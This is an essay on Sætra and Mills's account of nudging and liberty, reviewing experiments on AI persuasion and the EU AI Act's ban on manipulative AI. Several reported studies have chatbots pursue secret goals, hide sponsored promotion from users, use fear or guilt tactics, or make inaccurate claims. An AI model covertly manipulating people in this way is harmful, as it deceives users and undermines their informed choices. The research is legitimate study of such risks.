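Defenders of nudging say that people can easily resist a nudge. Sætra and Mills agree that resistibility matters, but argue that it varies between people and that personal data reduces it. They imagine nudges so well fitted to each person that almost everyone follows them, and the alternatives remain only to maintain an illusion of choice. High compliance alone would not prove that people had no real choice, since nearly everyone also follows a good map. The stronger point is that people cannot resist an influence they do not notice.

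A second defence is that nudges serve the target's own interests. Sætra and Mills answer that subversion depends on how the influence works, not on the intentions behind it. An example from Susser and colleagues supports them. Your friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking martinis, though you agree you shouldn't, and that you worry about your weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide not to drink. The decision is better by your own standards, but you would still feel manipulated if you found out. A benefit can justify such an influence without changing whether it interferes with liberty, just as a seat belt law can be good and still restrict drivers.

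The third defence is that nudges still work when people know about them, so they do not depend on trickery. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning* by asking university alumni and newspaper readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive for end-of-life care online. An advance directive records which treatments a person would want when too ill to say. The researchers randomly preselected answers that favoured either comfort or prolonging life. They told some participants about this beforehand and the rest afterwards, then asked everyone to complete a second form with nothing preselected.

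The table gives the percentage who chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| Situation | Comfort default | Prolonging default | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| First form, warned beforehand | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |

The warning seems to have weakened the default without eliminating its effect, but the evidence is modest. Among people warned beforehand, the difference was statistically significant for the average across treatments and for dialysis, but not for any of the other four treatments. Defaults also made no difference to people's overall goal, since more than three-quarters chose comfort in every condition.

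Sætra and Mills reply that people who follow a disclosed nudge may simply be accepting the manipulation. They describe the experiment as taking place in a hospital and suggest that the patients trusted the doctor, but the study had no patients or doctor. Participants also knew that others had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to read their own as a recommendation.

Sætra and Mills could draw a better reply from the results. People filling in the second form knew that the researchers had assigned the earlier defaults at random, yet those defaults still made a difference of 11 points. Telling people about an influence may therefore not give them control over it. But Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to be consistent, or not bothered to think again. Someone who knowingly lets an answer stand has not obviously been manipulated.

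### Privacy, regulation and persuasion

Sætra and Mills want government to limit psychological interference by companies and the state, and to secure the conditions people need to be free. They expect privacy protection to serve both aims.

Rules about data are an imprecise way to limit interference. Holmen describes a shop assistant who remembers that a customer always buys lace-up shoes and offers laces. The assistant has predicted the customer's preferences without consent and done nothing wrong. A ban on exploiting people's weaknesses would be more precise, but regulators would have to find out how each system influences its users.

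Sætra and Mills also want privacy to help people develop the competence to understand consequences and resist pressure. They write that it is senseless to call someone free who lacks these capacities. This brings them close to positive liberty, which they had hoped to do without. They could avoid the problem by following Berlin and treating competence as something that makes liberty valuable rather than as part of liberty itself.

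Finally, they favour replacing nudges with rational persuasion. An employer could explain the pension plan and ask everyone to choose, though it would still need a default for people who don't answer. Sætra and Mills accept that governments will sometimes need to use psychological interference for the good of society, as they do physical force, provided they do so openly and call it interference. The openness and democratic control that Schmidt requires of public nudging could then help determine when such interference is legitimate.

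## How strong is the influence of AI systems, and what does the law forbid?

Sætra and Mills's case for regulation depends on two empirical claims: that automated influence changes what people do, and that it works much better when the influencer holds personal data. There is good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds and choices. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, partly because few researchers have tested influence based on personal data in the hidden form that concerns Sætra most.

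### Do nudges work?

Sætra and Mills cite an experiment that Facebook ran with academic researchers on about 61 million adult users during the US congressional elections of 2010. Nearly all of them saw a message encouraging them to vote, along with the faces of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. One much smaller group saw the message without the faces, and another saw no message. Robert Bond and colleagues, who published the results in 2012, checked users against public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message, while the message alone made no measurable difference. The researchers estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes, including its indirect effect on users' friends.

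An effect this small hardly threatens any one voter's liberty, but it could decide a close election. The result also suggests that personal data can make such messages more effective, since Facebook had to know who each user's friends were. But the message openly asked people to vote and did not favour a party.

Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 measured effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size gives a randomly chosen person who was nudged about a 62% chance of scoring higher on the intended behaviour than someone who was not, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. When they corrected for this, the average fell to 0.04, or about a 51% chance, and they could not rule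 out that it was zero.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos largely avoided this problem by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", including unpublished trials. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges increased the behaviour they targeted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic trials.

These averages combine pension defaults with reminder letters, so they are a poor guide to the strongest nudges, such as the one a company keeps after testing a hundred designs. Still, the low averages are a reason not to assume that a nudge controls people just because somebody designed it to.

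### Personal data in open argument

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most often cited as evidence of the power of personal data. In the experiment, 900 people debated social and political questions online for about ten minutes, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

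GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent without them, which means it was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. But this comparison changes both the debater and the information. Measuring the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in their *Author Correction*, withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personal data may have helped a lot or not at all.

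A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), provides a more precise estimate. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers personalised the conversations by giving the model the user's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and using a second model to choose replies likely to persuade that user. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with gains from other changes.

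| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power (estimated) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

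The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the experiments, so personal data contributed little to the total.

Smaller studies give mixed results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that political messages tailored to people's demographics were no more persuasive than untailored ones, though they think better models or methods might succeed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones. Research is also scarce, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised the model's messages.

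These results are evidence against the idea that knowing a few facts about a person gives an AI system great power over them. They weaken Sætra's argument less than they seem to, because a list of demographic facts reveals much less than years of records about when someone gambles or what keeps them scrolling. Also, even a model with no profile can respond to what the person writes, so the "generic" conversations were already partly personal.

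AI can be very effective at persuading people through open argument, even without a profile of them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. It also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. The researchers think AI did better mainly because it can supply more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

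Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers contacted again.

Sætra and Mills would accept some of this as rational persuasion, but their definition excludes lies. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. A conversation can therefore mislead people even when its aim is disclosed.

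### Hidden influence

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested influence that people did not know about. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. In some versions the chatbot tried to sell these books, and in one of those it also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

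| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

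The detection score is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were in fact sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less effective, but it still sold almost twice as many sponsored books as the search engine, and only 14.6% of its users reported any bias. Labels made little difference to what people chose, which suggests that disclosure isn't enough to protect them.

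This comes close to what Sætra and Mills call subversion of the will, although the chatbot had no profile of its users. But the stakes were low. Participants could exchange their book for one dollar, and most did in every version. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, only about 5% more of the people who had talked to a promoting chatbot gave up their book.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a wider range of decisions. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a secret goal, such as getting them to pick the riskier fund. Others read cards with a similar slant. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to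 fear or guilt, while another was given only the goal and told not to deceive.

In the policy conversations, the first version used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both influenced people more than the cards did, but neither was reliably better than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. The model had its greatest effect on investment decisions and its smallest on health, where the version without special tactics was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. The researchers did not test highly personalised techniques, so their results do not show whether personal data would have made the model more effective.

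A smaller trial, with 233 participants, supports this. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents with hidden incentives moved participants towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Agents that had only the hidden incentive were nearly as effective as those that also used psychological strategies. If this is right, looking for known psychological strategies is a poor way to detect manipulation.

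*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion. The researchers collected 1,035 conversations in which people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some of them the chatbot had a hidden aim. They applied nine existing measures of manipulation or persuasion to the transcripts. Eight had no reliable relation to how much people's beliefs changed, and the ninth had only a weak one. The researchers also asked four language models to predict the change in belief. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

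The experiment closest to Sætra's worry combined hidden influence with intimate data. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual reality headsets while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale in those conversations. Across the whole study, including conversations after the researchers disclosed the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% without.

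The differences are striking, but the sample was tiny. Only the chatbot with sensing had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and those instructions may explain some of the effect. In an earlier check with the same system, judges almost always saw emotional adaptation when the chatbot had both data and instructions, but rarely when it had only one. A larger trial would need to give both chatbots the same instructions and vary only the data.

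### Sætra's later concerns about citizens

All these experiments measure the effect of one or a few conversations. Sætra has since become interested in what happens when people use AI all the time. In September 2025 he discussed his book *How to Save Democracy from AI* on the podcast Pondering AI. He argued that people who let AI summarise, analyse and write for them get less practice in skills that democracy needs. Citizens must be able to follow a complicated argument, work out what matters in it, and explain their own view in terms another person can accept.

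He also worries that chatbots in public services will lead people to see themselves as the government's customers, who assess what they receive, rather than as citizens, who have obligations and help decide what the state should do.

One of his examples is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which collects the opinions of a group and drafts a statement its members can support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Sætra objects that people can reach agreement this way without talking to each other, and so without learning what the others want or why. When the host raised the danger of manipulative design, he replied that it would be "endemic" in such systems and that people who approve of their own manipulation call it nudging.

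This is a prediction, and Sætra offered no measurements to support it in the interview. The persuasion experiments do not test it either, because a person could resist every attempt to change their vote and still lose the habit of arguing with neighbours. The prediction extends his and Mills's earlier point about the competence to resist pressure.

### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. We can see how much the ban covers by applying it to Sætra and Mills's example of a political party that tries to win votes by showing each voter images of people they admire.

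The ban applies only to AI systems, so it covers a party that uses software to choose or generate the images but not one whose staff match photographs to voters by hand.

For the ban to apply, the system must also use subliminal techniques, which work below the level of consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Inventing a celebrity's support would be deceptive, but it is harder to say whether using a genuine photograph that only hints at support would be. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The party could say it was only advertising, even though it chose the images to influence the voter unnoticed.

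The technique must also aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, a party could meet this condition unintentionally, and Sætra and Mills likewise hold that interference need not be intentional. But the voter can still read the manifestos, so a regulator might struggle to show that the images appreciably impaired the voter's ability to make an informed decision.

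The distortion must then lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Experiments can show this for a group but seldom for an individual. In the bookshop experiment, about 18 more people in every hundred chose a sponsored book with the secretive chatbot than with the search engine, but nobody can tell which of the 41 who chose one with the chatbot would have chosen differently with the search engine.

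Finally, the decision must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The recitals mention important effects on physical or psychological health and on financial interests. Voting for a different party does not obviously harm the voter in these ways, and a court would hesitate to call one party's victory a harm. The campaign would therefore probably fall outside the ban even if it met all the other conditions.

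A separate part of Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. This ban fits the bookmaker that sends offers to gamblers at their weakest moment better than it fits the party, because gambling losses can be ruinous. But a weakness for late-night betting is not a listed vulnerability, so a regulator would have to connect it to one of the listed grounds, for example through the gambler's debts, or rely on the general ban on manipulation.

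The requirement of significant harm is the main difference between the ban and Sætra's principle. For Sætra and Mills, influence can interfere with liberty even when it benefits the person influenced, whereas the Act does not ban harmless manipulation. The Act would probably not apply to the secretive bookseller, although other consumer rules on hidden advertising might. Lawmakers had a reason for this limit, because a ban on all hidden influence would cover much ordinary selling. But the limit also means that a system could lead millions of people to make slightly worse decisions without seriously harming any of them. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller harms than the Act requires, partly because these might add up to a large harm to society.

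Other EU rules would affect the campaign more. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so it regulates them without banning them. A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It lets advertisers use personal data to target people online only if those people have explicitly consented to that use, and it forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. The party would find it hard to build its campaign within these limits, which are close to the privacy protection that Sætra and Mills proposed.

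### AI that asks questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes changing the design of AI systems. He argues that modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle well, so those who refuse AI's help may become less able to get what they want. But those who accept its recommendations may end up living by someone else's priorities, in what he calls "autocomplete for life". He fears that large-scale nudging through AI could become a kind of soft totalitarianism.

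Koralus rejects Sunstein's view that choice architecture is inevitable. He points out that many old cities took shape gradually without a planner, and it would be odd to say they prove that urban planning is inevitable. Similarly, every choice has some setting, but that setting need not be designed to steer people.

His alternative is an AI that works more like Socrates, asking questions that help people examine their own reasons. If someone unsure about a pension asked for help, the system might ask when they hope to retire, what debts they have, and what would change their mind. It would keep the problem manageable without choosing a savings rate for them.

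Questions can steer people too. A system that asks about poverty in old age but never about debt will lead more people to save. Koralus's design would therefore need some check on which questions the system asks, and it would still need personal information to ask useful ones. Companies that profit from persuasion also have little reason to adopt the design. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and asking about people's experiences, the models were less persuasive than when they were simply told to persuade.
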